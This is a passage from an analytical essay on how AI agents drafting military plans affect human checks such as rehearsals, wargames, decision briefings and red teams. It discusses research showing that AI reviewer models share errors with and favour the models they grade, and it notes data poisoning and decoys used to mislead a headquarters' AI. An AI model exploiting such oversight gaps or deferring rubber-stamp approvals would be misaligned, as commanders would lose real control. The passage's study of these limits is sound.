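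Fawley goes further, arguing that a detailed rehearsal can make up for much of what is missing from a rushed or incomplete order. His regiment holds more than 24 combined arms rehearsals a year and regards them as the most important part of planning and preparation. This is one unit's judgement of its own practice, and the unit is unusual because it plays the enemy at the Army's National Training Center in California and fights over the same desert repeatedly. Its leaders can fill gaps in an order from experience, whereas a division landing at an unfamiliar port has less experience to draw on.

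### What a rehearsal leaves untested

The 2014 manual calls the rehearsal "a coordination event, not an analysis". Staffs compare courses of action earlier, by wargaming them before the commander chooses one. By the time of the rehearsal, subordinate units have written their own orders based on that choice, and a major change would force them to start again with little time left. The manual therefore restricts changes to those essential for success or for reducing risk. If an agent recommended the wrong port, the rehearsal will mostly improve the landing there rather than correct the choice.

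The enemy in the rehearsal also comes from the planning. The intelligence officer portrays an enemy course of action that the commander selected earlier, based on the template the staff used in its wargame. If an agent's analysis overlooked the enemy's ability to mine the harbour, the model has no marker for mines, and the units practise against an enemy that behaves as their plan assumes.

The script is another weakness, since the execution matrix largely determines what participants rehearse. Human staffs write poor matrices too, but an agent that drafts both the order and the matrix is likely to leave the same event out of both. A staff could reduce this risk by asking someone who didn't work on the order to list the events that worry them most, then adding those events to the rehearsal.

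Participants can also speak from scripts. The Center for Army Lessons Learned recommends a standard list of responses for the supply rehearsal, so that players can answer without hesitation. An agent could fill in that list for every officer attending, and a fluent answer would then be little evidence that the officer understands the plan. The script stops helping when another unit is in the way. For example, a brigade commander who finds a fuel ship at the berth has to say how long the troops can wait on board, which the script doesn't cover.

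The problem is more serious if agents also wrote the subordinate plans. Suppose every unit's agent takes the unloading rate from the same planning table. The plans will fit together and the markers will never collide, even if one of the port's two cranes is broken. The port unit's leader may know about the broken crane, but has to know the unit's plan well enough to see that it relies on both cranes. A smooth rehearsal is much weaker evidence that the plans will work when one model supplied all the timings than when the participants worked them out separately.

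A rehearsal also covers only the order that exists when it is held. According to the U.S. Army's paper on division planning, a division turns newly approved plans into fragmentary orders daily. It could hardly assemble its commanders around a terrain model for each one, and agents may well increase the number of these orders.

### What trainers have seen

Army trainers have complained for decades about how units rehearse. Many units used back briefs instead of rehearsing, and others held rehearsals that were really briefings. Observers at the National Training Center reported in 1995 that rehearsing by critical event worked better than having each leader cover the mission from start to finish, because it made the connections between units clearer. Around the same time, trainers found that some fire support staffs briefed their plan without rehearsing it, so the headquarters could not be sure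 the people involved could carry it out unprompted. Companies and platoons often failed to use the time after a warning order to identify and practise critical tasks.

Rehearsals have persistently neglected supply. In the mid-1990s, brigades held long combined arms rehearsals that gave supply little attention or left it to the end. Some years later, observers found that brigades routinely rehearsed supply separately, but the commanders of the fighting units rarely attended. Ambulance crews often drove their routes for the first time under fire, and some had no working radio and no routes marked on their maps.

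The problem now also appears earlier, during planning. The Mission Command Training Program tests corps and division headquarters in ten-day simulated exercises. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) draws on four of these exercises and reports that staffs often integrate supply and protection poorly into their plans. They concentrate on movement and firepower, and assume that the supply planners will adapt to the finished plan. A rehearsal built on such a plan will probably have the same gap.

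The trainers use words such as "routinely" and "rarely" and give no counts, so it is hard to tell whether rehearsals have improved or how many errors they catch. An agent could at least copy every supply movement from the annexes into the execution matrix, which would make it harder to leave supply until the end, but the commanders of the fighting units would still have to attend and listen.

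## Plan tests, wargames and the commander's approval

The staff and the commander test the choice of plan before the rehearsal, which comes too late to change it. They use a briefing on the mission analysis, written tests of each course of action (COA), a wargame and a decision briefing. An AI agent can do much of the arithmetic in these checks and may do it better than a tired staff. But some checks require judging whether an assumption is safe or whether a gain is worth what the force gives up for it, and a person has to make that judgement and take responsibility for it.

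### The mission analysis briefing

Under NATO's manual, commanders who validate the mission analysis at this briefing also take ownership of the staff's view of the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action (COAs). The planning guidance that follows sets the criteria for choosing between the force's own COAs.

Later steps depend on the assumptions in this briefing. NATO's planners check each assumption against the risks they have already listed, and if it proves false they need a branch plan. Suppose the planners of the port landing assume that both of the port's cranes work. The briefing should state this assumption and the risk of slow unloading, so that the commander can have the cranes checked. If the draft states as fact that the cranes work, or doesn't mention them, the commander won't know there is an assumption to question.

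*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models leave such things out. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, Thunderforge's main contractor. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as an intelligence summary, the initiating order and the commander's guidance. Twenty models read the documents and each wrote mission analysis briefs, which the researchers cut off at 3,000 words. Another language model checked the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements from the experts. One requirement was to keep an operation to protect civilians clearly apart from planning for regime change.

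The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when it had to infer a judgement that no document stated. The briefs did best on the limits placed on the operation (72 percent) and worst on the information the commander would need before deciding (31 percent).

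About six in ten failures were omissions, and fewer than two in a hundred were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one crisis, a table named seven partner governments. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the paragraph with that table three times, but referred to them only as "willing regional partners". A reviewer who checked the citations would have passed it. The briefs also made three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as presenting a moderately confident assessment as a confirmed fact.

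These results suggest that the mission analysis briefing is a weak check on an agent's draft if the commander only listens to it. People notice false statements more easily than omissions. A checklist of headings would help little, because the models' instructions already named the twelve parts of a mission analysis. The commander, or an officer who has read the source documents, needs an independent idea of what the analysis should conclude.

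Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human staffs to compare, since one takes a planning team a week or more to write, so MA-Bench does not show that agents do this work worse than people. Experts also disagree about what a brief contains. Four planners graded the same 190 items and split two to two on 26 of them. The models wrote in a single pass, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher without the word limit, so an agent that works in several steps and checks its own draft might do better. A content filter also cut off nine of the fifty briefs by Claude Fable 5.1, which could delay a headquarters in a crisis.

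### Five tests of a course of action

NATO's planners test each tentative course of action for viability before they offer it to the commander. They must change or drop any that fails one of the five tests. The table lists the tests and shows, for each, what a checker could settle from the documents and what needs judgement.

| Test | What it asks | Documents can settle | Judgement must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
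| Feasibility | Is the COA possible with the time, space and resources likely to be available? | Distances, loads, rates and stocks | Whether the resources will be there |
| Acceptability | Are the likely gains worth the costs, including casualties, collateral effects and media reaction? | Whether the COA states its costs and stays within set limits | Whether the gains are worth the costs |
| Completeness and compliance | Does it cover when, who, what, why, where and, to some extent, how? Does it follow allied doctrine? | Nearly all of this | Whether a departure from doctrine makes sense |
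| Exclusivity | Does it differ enough from the other COAs to show its own advantages and disadvantages? | Differences in forces, routes and timing | Whether those differences matter |
| Suitability | Does it accomplish the mission and follow the planning guidance? | Conflicts with the written guidance | Whether it would accomplish the mission |

Feasibility can largely be judged by checking the finished plan. In an invented example, a heavy brigade has 1,200 vehicles and the port can unload 300 a day with two cranes, so unloading takes four days. An agent could repeat that calculation for every berth and ship in seconds.

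If one crane is broken, the port unloads 150 vehicles a day and the brigade needs eight days. Redoing the calculation will not reveal this, because it would use the same false unloading rate. Someone must trace the rate to its source and ask the port-opening unit or the harbour authority whether it is still correct.

Acceptability is different because no fact about the port can settle whether taking it is worth fifty casualties. An agent can estimate the casualties and describe the likely reaction at home. If the commander has set a limit on casualties, the agent can also compare its estimate with that limit, but it is then applying a judgement the commander has already made. If the agent also proposed the limit and the commander approved it without much thought, the COA may pass the test even though nobody decided how many casualties the port was worth.

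The exclusivity test may become harder to apply when agents write the COAs. A human planning group with a day to work produces a handful of options, which a commander can tell apart. An agent can produce dozens that all land at the same port and differ only in the order of the ships. All of them may be feasible and complete, yet leave the commander without a real alternative.

### What the Nellis experiments measured

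The US Air Force has tested AI tools on a similar task in a series of experiments called DASH. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account by Henley, reports the results of the third, held in 2025. The problems set included planning long-range strikes and moving aircraft to other bases. The best AI tool produced COAs in under a minute, and 97 percent of them counted as viable and tactically valid. Human operators took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their COAs met that standard.

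This compares the best of several tools with human performance in general. Six companies and one in-house Air Force team took part, but Henley gives no scores for the other tools and does not say who judged the COAs or how many there were.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97 percent result had prepared the material for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written parts. The human participants received the same briefing package of about 20 pages but had to remember it under deliberate stress. They had one hour for problems outside their normal training, and one of them was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.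 They also lacked their usual classified networks and data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an experienced staff would compare on a familiar problem, or how the tool would perform on disordered data.

The experiment still gives some reason to expect agents to do well on feasibility. According to Henley, the tools weighed fuel, time, routes, the mix of forces and risk. Ohlund's team saw no invented facts in the output. Weather played only a limited part because the people running the experiment announced events such as airfield closures by hand. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator, called some of the output "80% solutions" that gave planners a starting point. The War on the Rocks essay says experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable.

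None of the tools was ready for operational use, Ohlund told Breaking Defense. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the model his team uses to develop an executable plan.

In the previous experiment, DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. At one minute each, an officer would need about five hours to review one vendor's roughly 300 solutions to a single problem. The Air Force rated the software about as accurate as people, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said that, for the foreseeable future, people would have to check whether plans were viable.

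People can do that for 300 options only if software discards most of them first. The filter's rules then determine which options the commander sees. If it ranks options by speed, a slower landing with fewer casualties may never reach the briefing. A commander who wants to take responsibility for the choice should therefore approve the filter's criteria as well as the top-ranked option.

### Wargaming with and without people

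The staff next analyses the COAs in more detail and, if time allows, wargames them. In NATO's procedure, the friendly side makes a move, the enemy reacts and the friendly side responds. The players then assess what happened, and the result sets the conditions for the next cycle. Specialists and liaison officers contribute, a referee determines the conclusions, and each team's scribe records changes to the plan. Ideally, the staff plays every COA against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy action.

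In the port landing, the friendly player might send in the port-opening unit, and the enemy player might respond by mining the harbour approach. The friendly player must then wait for minesweepers or switch to a second port. The logistics officer objects that the second port cannot take heavy vehicles. The staff records a decision point for the commander and a need for better intelligence on mines, neither of which was in the original plan.

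According to NATO's manual, the results of such a game "do not validate or invalidate a COA", and the staff should treat them as data points that highlight risk and opportunity. The manual says the real value is the understanding that the commander and staff gain of the operation, the enemy and the surroundings.

This conflicts with Scale AI's vision of agents that run thousands of simulations overnight to validate courses of action. More runs reduce chance variation in the result but cannot correct a mistake in the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a landing succeeds in 80 percent of 10,000 simulated runs. Chance alone would usually put that figure off by no more than about one percentage point. But the simulation left out mines. If there is a 30 percent chance that the enemy has laid them, and a landing through mines succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the true figure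 is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20, or 62 percent, while another 10,000 runs would still give about 80.

NATO also defines a wargame as an activity in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. If agents play both sides and nobody watches, the exercise doesn't meet that definition. It is closer to what the manual's annex on wargaming calls operational analysis, which includes mathematical models and simulations. The annex treats such analysis as optional support for a wargame and warns that its results are only as good as the initial factors.

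Such a run could still be useful for estimating casualties, finding clashes in timing and listing the enemy moves that most often defeat the plan. But if no one plays, officers don't get practice in making the decisions. An officer who had to choose between the two ports during the game will probably recognise the same choice sooner on the third day of the landing than one who only read a summary.

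A headquarters could keep people involved in the wargame by having an agent play only the enemy. Or agents could run the simulations overnight, and the commander and staff could replay the few worst runs in the morning. This would also ease a problem noted in the manual, that wargaming can take a lot of time and staff. The agents would save time by finding the worst runs, but people would still have to decide what to do about the mines.

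The manual offers little help with these arrangements. Its wargaming annex allows computer-assisted simulation but does not mention AI. The annex on future planning mentions AI in only a few lines about data-informed decisions and support for targeting. The manual advises cyberspace planners to identify weaknesses in automated systems, including data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the data a system uses. War on the Rocks adds that an enemy can mislead a headquarters' AI with decoys and false signals without touching the software. A wargaming agent that shares the planning agent's false picture of the harbour will not expose the error, but a red team with its own sources might.

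### The decision briefing

After the wargame, the staff compares the courses of action and recommends one. NATO lets the commander choose the comparison method, which may use free text, one-word ratings, ranks or numbers. The weights in a numerical comparison can hide a judgement, even though numbers look the most objective.

Suppose one course of action (COA) scores 9 for speed and 4 for safety, and another scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, the fast COA wins by 6.5 to 6. If speed counts for 40 percent and safety for 60, the safe one wins by 6.2 to 6. A checker can confirm both sums without learning how much the commander cares about speed. If the commander set the criteria and weights before seeing any COA, the comparison applies the commander's own priorities. If an agent suggested both the weights and the scores, it may in effect have chosen the COA.

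At the briefing, the staff reviews the situation, the assumptions, the wargame and the comparison. The commander then decides, using the staff's recommendation and a personal estimate, experience and judgement. Commanders also seek advice from their subordinate commanders, especially when time is short. This advice is more valuable when an agent has drafted the courses of action, because subordinate commanders know the state of their own units and may have had no part in the draft.

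The manual also says that the commander should explain the reasons for the decision, including why any risks were accepted. This explanation is probably better evidence than the approval itself that someone has made the judgement. A commander might say that relying on a single port is an acceptable risk because the alternative would delay the brigade by a week, and that news of mines would change the decision. The staff can record that reason and check it against later events. If the commander only repeats the agent's rationale, the staff has little evidence that anyone weighed the risk.

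Staffs can also submit the recommendation in writing. This saves a meeting, but the commander can't question the planners in person and they don't hear the commander's reasons. War on the Rocks cites work by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology on how little protection a "human in the loop" gives when an interface pushes users to defer to the machine. A screen with one recommended course of action and a button to approve it would meet the formal requirement for a human decision, but it would make agreeing much easier than thinking the decision through.

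### US reviews during planning

US joint headquarters plan under Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*. The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated* reports a new edition in December 2020, and MA-Bench takes its standards from that edition. A newer, restricted edition may be in force, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* lists the manual without a date, and viewing the full list of publications requires an access card.

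US joint planners have long used five criteria to review plans: adequacy, feasibility, acceptability, completeness and compliance with doctrine. Adequacy corresponds roughly to NATO's suitability. None of the five corresponds to NATO's exclusivity, because a reviewer of a finished plan has no rival courses of action to compare it with. The criteria divide between calculation and judgement much as NATO's do. A machine can easily check compliance, but the result may do little to decide whether a plan is approved, because the Joint Chiefs describe doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as paramount.

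Assessing risk takes calculation and judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines risk as the probability and consequence of an event causing harm to something valued. An agent can estimate how likely the enemy is to sink a ship, but a responsible leader has to decide how much the ship matters compared with an early landing.

The US system also brings in leaders from outside the planning headquarters. The Lightning Press' *Joint Operation Planning*, a guide to older joint doctrine, describes in-progress reviews, in which civilian and military leaders discuss subjects such as assumptions, capability gaps and acceptable risk while a plan is still being developed. The Secretary of Defense generally reviews plans that national guidance requires, while a combatant commander may review plans that he or she ordered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *Management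 and Review of Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP)-Tasked Plans* (2011) clarified the use of a separate annex for review by agencies outside the Pentagon.

These reviews test the document and also require the planners to discuss their assumptions with people who can reject those assumptions. Holding several reviews lets leaders change an assumption before much of the plan depends on it. If an agent can write a whole plan in hours, a headquarters may be tempted to hold only one review at the end, when the plan looks finished and changes seem unwelcome.

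Alternatively, the agent could write a fresh plan for each review. Changes would then take little effort, but the new draft might drop something leaders had already settled. If they agreed in March to rely on two ports and the June draft uses only one, they may not notice unless someone compares the drafts. An agent can easily make that comparison, but the leaders still have to decide whether one port is enough.

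## Red teams

A command red team searches its own headquarters' plan for unexamined premises, gaps in the reasoning and alternatives the planners passed over. Much of this is critical reading, which works whether a person or an AI agent wrote the plan. The rest is getting planners to say what they took for granted, which is harder when an AI agent wrote the draft.

### Questioning the plan, playing the enemy

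The US Joint Staff issued a note, *Command Red Team*, in May 2016. It covers how to use a red team in joint planning, analysis and decision-making, according to Inside Defense. The note, quoted in FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, lists the team's jobs, which include challenging assumptions and countering groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too easily.

The note's main condition is that a red team should be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff. Even when the two groups study the same problem, different people should approve each group's work. Otherwise the habits that shaped the intelligence assessment would also shape the criticism of it.

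People often confuse a red team with a red cell, which plays the enemy in a wargame. In the port landing, the red cell would decide where to lay mines. The red team would ask why the planners believe the port has two working cranes, or why the landing needs that port at all. Gerber (2026), who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, explains in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* that wargaming finds a plan's weaknesses against an enemy, while red teaming finds flaws in the thinking behind it. A plan can do well in a wargame even if it relies on a partner force that is too weak for its task.

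The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) has separate entries for red cell activities and the red team, and an appendix on the red team. Army doctrine says less about red teams. In *Maximize Your Returns*, Oren (2026) counted ten mentions of red teaming in the more than 400 pages of the Army's 2022 planning manual, compared with 61 in the Marine manual. The Air Force publication he checked had two paragraphs on red teams, in which the red team represents the enemy.

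Red teamers do not normally write a rival plan. *Red Teaming* (2019) says they neither replace nor duplicate the staff, and Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* warns against treating them as a shadow staff. Oren, however, would have them develop courses of action too. That would give the commander more options, but a team that has written one option is no longer independent when it criticises the others.

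### Who has to have one

Much of the guidance on red teams is voluntary. FAS describes the Joint Staff's note as non-binding. Joint Publication 5-0 later encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review, as Gerber recounts, but this does not oblige a headquarters to staff one. The Army's own guide is the *Red Team Handbook* from its former red team school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS). The handbook carries a caveat that its contents are not official doctrine.

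Britain has moved away from formal teams. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), which replaced a 2013 guide, concentrates on techniques anyone can use. NATO prefers the term "alternative analysis", which Armed Forces Journal says is meant to stress independent review. CART's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) cites the second edition of NATO's handbook on the subject, published in December 2017.

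The June 2026 edition of AJP-5, NATO's main planning manual, has an annex on wargaming but no section or annex on red teams or alternative analysis. NATO also treats doctrine such as AJP-5 as descriptive and leaves prescription to policy. A firm requirement for red teams would more naturally belong in the Military Committee's planning policy or in the Comprehensive Operations Planning Directive (COPD), the more detailed directive that Allied Command Operations builds on AJP-5. A NATO commander who wants a red team should therefore appoint one early rather than rely on AJP-5 to require it.

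A 2017 U.S. Marine Corps bulletin told the commanders of expeditionary forces and brigades to use their red teams as fully as possible in planning, wargames and exercises. It also assigned an officer to teach at the Army's school, so the Marines were relying on an institution that soon lost its funding.

### The school that closed

The Army founded UFMCS at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004 (according to Gerber and Oren) or 2005 (according to the school's handbook), after the 2003 invasion of Iraq had exposed serious planning failures. In October 2020 its director, Mark French, announced that the Army would withdraw the school's funding from 1 October 2021 and spend the $2.5 million on other priorities. In a statement included in Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020), he said this would leave the Department of Defense unable to train red teamers. Red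 Team Thinking is a red-teaming firm and so has an interest in the subject, but others also objected, including a former Army Special Forces commander who told Coffee or Die that the decision was shortsighted.

The school closed in 2021 without a designated successor. According to Gerber, red team education is now scattered across service schools and online modules, and many commands have kept their red cells but given up the standing teams that questioned the command's own reasoning. In September 2024, Oren queried the Army's personnel requirements and found 235 positions for qualified red teamers across the active force, the National Guard and the Reserve. The number of people trained to fill them may be lower.

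How much the Army lost is hard to measure, because the evidence that red teams improve plans is mostly anecdotal. Oren suggests that a red team could have kept the Army from misjudging what would bring victory in Iraq, but nobody can test that claim. Gerber's account is more useful because she describes what happened to her team's advice. In 2013, command plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions. Afghanistan's government fell in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

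A former member chose these two cases, and they don't show how often the team raised a false alarm. Being right was not enough because the planners, though they acknowledged the alternatives, had no duty to show them to the people making the decision and no orders to develop contingency plans. An AI critic would face the same obstacle.

### A key assumptions check, step by step

UFMCS teaches dozens of techniques. An agent's draft most affects the key assumptions check, which UFMCS took from the analysts Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson. The check works best at the start of planning but can be useful at any point before the headquarters settles its judgement.

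The table applies its four steps to the port landing, with 1,200 vehicles to unload at 300 a day.

| Step | What the text can supply | What needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the current line of reasoning | The brigade starts landing on day five and has its vehicles by the end of day eight | Whether this is what the commander decided |
| List every premise, stated or unstated | Stated premises, and those the arithmetic requires | Premises that planners relied on without writing them down |
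| Challenge each premise and keep those that must be true | Contradictions, and what happens to the schedule if a premise is false | How confident anyone is, and why |
| Link the premises and start with the most connected | Most of the links | A vote if several premises tie |

In the third step, the team asks what might undermine each premise and whether it could have been true once but be false now. A reader can answer some of this from the documents, which may show, for example, that if one crane fails, unloading takes twice as long and the attack that follows may have to wait. Judging whether the crane is likely to fail requires somebody who knows the crane.

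For the fourth step, suppose five premises survive:

1. The port can unload 300 vehicles a day.
2. Both cranes work.
3. Local crews will operate the cranes.
4. The quay is clear by day five.
5. The harbour approach has no mines.

The first premise depends on the second, third and fourth, so it has three links. The fourth also depends on the fifth, because the port-opening unit must get its ships in, so it has two links. The others have one each. Under UFMCS's rule, the team would question the unloading rate first and the quay second.

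An agent can draw this diagram in seconds, but the number of links measures only how much other premises bear on each one. The mines rank near the bottom, with a single link, though they could stop the whole landing. The team can start from the count but still has to decide which premise would do the most damage if it failed.

### Premises that nobody chose

The second step is the hardest, even when people wrote the plan. UFMCS describes hidden assumptions as ideas that people often hold unconsciously, seldom examine and almost never challenge, so a planner can't simply list them on request.

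A good questioner can draw out assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, a questioner might ask a logistics officer why unloading takes four days, and the officer says the port handles 300 vehicles a day. When the questioner asks where that figure comes from, the officer remembers a peacetime exercise in which local crews worked the cranes around the clock. The plan needs those crews, but the officer may not have realised it until then.

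If an agent wrote the schedule, the logistics officer may have no such memory. The figure could have reached the draft in several ways, and each requires a different search. It may come from a source document, where a reviewer can find it. It may come from an officer's instructions to the agent, in which case that officer can explain it. Another agent may have produced it earlier, so that it looks like an established fact by the time the drafting agent uses it. Or the model may have filled a gap with a figure typical of ports in its training data, and then it can't be traced to a document or a person.

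NATO also requires somebody to judge whether each assumption is realistic and necessary, but this last kind of premise, which enters through the agent, may reach the commander without anyone having judged it.

Gerber also argues that AI planning tools can hide biases from their training data and give confident answers that rest on unvalidated assumptions. She offers no example from a real headquarters, but the *MA-Bench* briefs that restated uncertain assessments as confirmed facts give her concern some support. A red team reading such a brief would have no hint that those assessments needed checking.

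A headquarters can recover some of these premises without relying on the agent's explanations. It could require a source for every figure, date and capability in the draft, and treat any item without a source as an assumption that a named officer must accept or reject. This would catch the invented port rate, but not a premise that the draft never mentions.

The red team can also change one input and have the agent draft the schedule again. If the team tells the agent that only one crane works, and the end of unloading moves from day eight to day twelve, the schedule depends on the cranes. If the dates stay the same, the agent may have ignored the change, or the schedule may depend on something else. The team would need to repeat each version a few times, since a model can give different answers to the same request. Few human staffs would agree to rewrite a plan twenty times, so an agent's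 draft is easier to test this way than a captain's. The team can only test the inputs it thinks to change.

### A premortem, step by step

In a premortem, the participants suppose the plan has already failed and explain why. UFMCS took the technique from the psychologist Gary Klein and recommends it just before the wargame. By then people tend to be confident in their plan, and imagining its failure makes doubt acceptable.

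The participants make sure they know the plan. The leader then announces that it has failed and asks what caused the failure. Everybody spends several minutes writing down reasons alone, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the rest. The leader goes around the room, taking one reason at a time from each person and recording it where all can see, until the ideas run out. Nobody may judge an idea during this round, even with a groan or an eye roll. The group then returns to the plan, decides how to reduce each danger and assigns someone to make each change. It keeps the list and reviews it periodically as the operation develops.

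For the port landing, the list of possible failures might include mines, a broken crane, a storm and a fuel ship in the wrong berth. An agent that has read the plan could produce these and many more. It might well do better than a tired staff at finding failures that follow from the plan's text, such as air cover that ends before the last ship has unloaded.

Participants in a premortem can contribute what the documents leave out. The engineer might know that the survey of the quay is three years old, and the civil affairs officer might have heard that the harbour pilots are leaving the city. Neither needs to have drafted the plan to explain how it could fail. The second step of the assumptions check depends on what the author had in mind, so the premortem is better suited to a draft that no human wrote, provided the participants have read it closely. If they know the draft only from an agent's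 summary, they can hardly explain how the parts it omits might fail.

The red team still lacks the doubts a planner develops by trying other schedules. If an agent tried them instead, the team could ask it for the schedules it rejected, provided it saved them.

When an agent takes part, the leader could first collect the officers' reasons the plan might fail, then add the agent's. If the officers see the agent's list of a hundred failures at the start, they will probably discuss it instead of writing their own. Collecting their reasons first also keeps the engineer's remark about the survey from getting lost in the agent's list.

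### A second model as the red team

A headquarters can hardly interview the AI agent that wrote a draft, so it may be tempted to ask another language model what is wrong with the draft. The second model can come from a different developer, since the Pentagon's AI platform offers models from several companies.

The benefit of using a second model as the red team depends on how often it misses the same things as the drafting model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drafting model overlooks 20 of every 100 important assumptions. A second model that also misses a fifth of them, independently of the first, would overlook 4 of those 20. If it tends to miss what the first one missed and overlooks half of the 20, 10 remain. The second model is still useful, but a commander who assumes the two models' errors are independent will expect 4 overlooked assumptions when there are 10.

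Research on ordinary language tasks suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they chose among the wrong answers at random, they would agree only a third of the time on a question with four options. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Changing suppliers may therefore help least with the strongest models, which a headquarters would most like to use.

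The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how many of the first model's errors a second would miss. It is still a problem for a red team, because the same false answer from two models will look like confirmation.

A reviewing model may also rate a draft too highly if it resembles the model's own work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far different models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Models that graded other models' answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

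Some of this favouritism may be deserved, since a strong model that prefers its own answer is often right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from harmful self-preference by using problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming with verifiable answers. Much of the capable models' self-preference was justified. But when a strong model got a problem wrong, it was more biased towards its own answer than a weak model was. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this harmful bias.

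None of these studies used military plans, and developers have since replaced many of the models. Most of the tasks also had a correct answer, whereas a red team often has to judge whether a premise is safe enough. The results are good reason to doubt that two models amount to two independent opinions, but a headquarters can't use them to estimate how many errors a second model would catch in an operation order.

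A more basic problem is that both models may read the same files. If the port survey lists two working cranes, a reviewing model will probably accept that, whichever developer trained it. The Joint Staff's rule on independence addresses this problem because it covers separation in thinking as well as in organisation. The reviewing model would therefore need instructions from somebody outside the planning group and access to other sources. It could also list the assumptions it would make from the source documents before it sees the draft. Comparing that list with the draft's assumptions would show more than asking the model whether the draft looks sound, because it would have made the list without a finished text to agree with.

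Plans can also be checked in a simulator. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had several language model agents draft tactical plans, then tested the plans in a combat simulator against an opponent that predicts where important units will move. The average suppression rate, their measure of the pressure on a plan, was 31.8 percent higher with this opponent than with a conventional rule-based one. The researchers warn that language models reviewing only text can be overconfident about plans that would fail when carried out. The simulator can expose a route that is too slow or a weapon that is out of range. But the opponent acts as a red cell and does not test the plan's assumptions about its own side's resources, such as the number of working cranes.

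### Cheap, at every level and unafraid of rank

The strongest argument for an AI red team is that most headquarters would otherwise have none. Oren wants trained red teamers in divisions, brigades and battalions, but the Army has 235 positions for them and no longer has the school that trained them. A battalion of about 600 people is unlikely to get a standing team, but it could have an agent search a draft for unstated premises the night before the order goes out. This would take little staff time.

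An agent also has no promotion to lose, so it can write that the commander's favourite port is a poor choice without needing a senior leader's protection. According to UFMCS, plans can go wrong when a junior person knows of a problem but is afraid to contradict someone senior. NWDC's *Maritime Commander's Red Team Handbook* (2019) describes modern commanders as surrounded by gatekeepers and sycophants, and presents red teaming as an attempt to solve that problem. *Red Teaming* adds that a team needs "top cover", meaning a senior leader who protects it.

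An AI agent's objection to a plan still has to reach the commander. If the agent reports to the operations officer whose plan it criticises, that officer can delete the objection without anyone noticing. Software is also easier to ignore than a colonel. Whoever decides whether to pass on the agent's objections may hold some back for fear of rank, as a human critic might have done.

An agent can also raise too many objections. If told to find fault, it will find some in any plan, and an officer with 200 objections to read has to work out which ones matter, just as an officer with hundreds of machine-made courses of action does.

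Oren rejects the idea that AI can replace red teams. His main evidence is a trial that Major Stephen Houghton described in 2023, in which the US Marine Corps Forces Reserve used ChatGPT as the red team in a wargame. Its recommendations looked impressive at first but did not form a coherent strategy. The trial is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable, and it involved playing an opponent rather than questioning the headquarters' own assumptions. Oren's argument for human red teams is stronger when a plan depends on how much risk the commander will accept, because no model can decide that for the commander.

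For a brigade without a red team, an agent's criticism is clearly better than none. For a division that can assemble five officers from outside the planning group, it is a poor substitute, because those officers can telephone the harbour and ask about the cranes. The two also work well together, with the agent checking the text for contradictions, missing sources and premises that the arithmetic requires, and the officers spending their time on the few points that depend on facts outside the documents.

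Gerber proposes requiring that red team findings go to the commander and that planners record why they set any aside. US intelligence agencies have had a similar rule for alternative analyses since 2015. Gerber's rule would be especially useful for a plan that an agent drafted. To reject an objection about the unloading rate, an officer would have to explain in writing why 300 vehicles a day is a safe figure, and might be the first person in the headquarters to consider the question. The headquarters should therefore not let the agent write that explanation.

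## Murder boards and the questioning of briefers

A murder board, the practice session before an important briefing, needs someone to stand up and answer questions, whereas a red team can criticise a plan without its author present. The murder board is therefore the clearest drafter check of the six, and the one weakened most when an AI agent writes the draft. The board can question the agent instead, and some of the answers will be useful, but research on language models gives little reason to trust an agent's account of why it chose something.

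### A custom of uncertain origin

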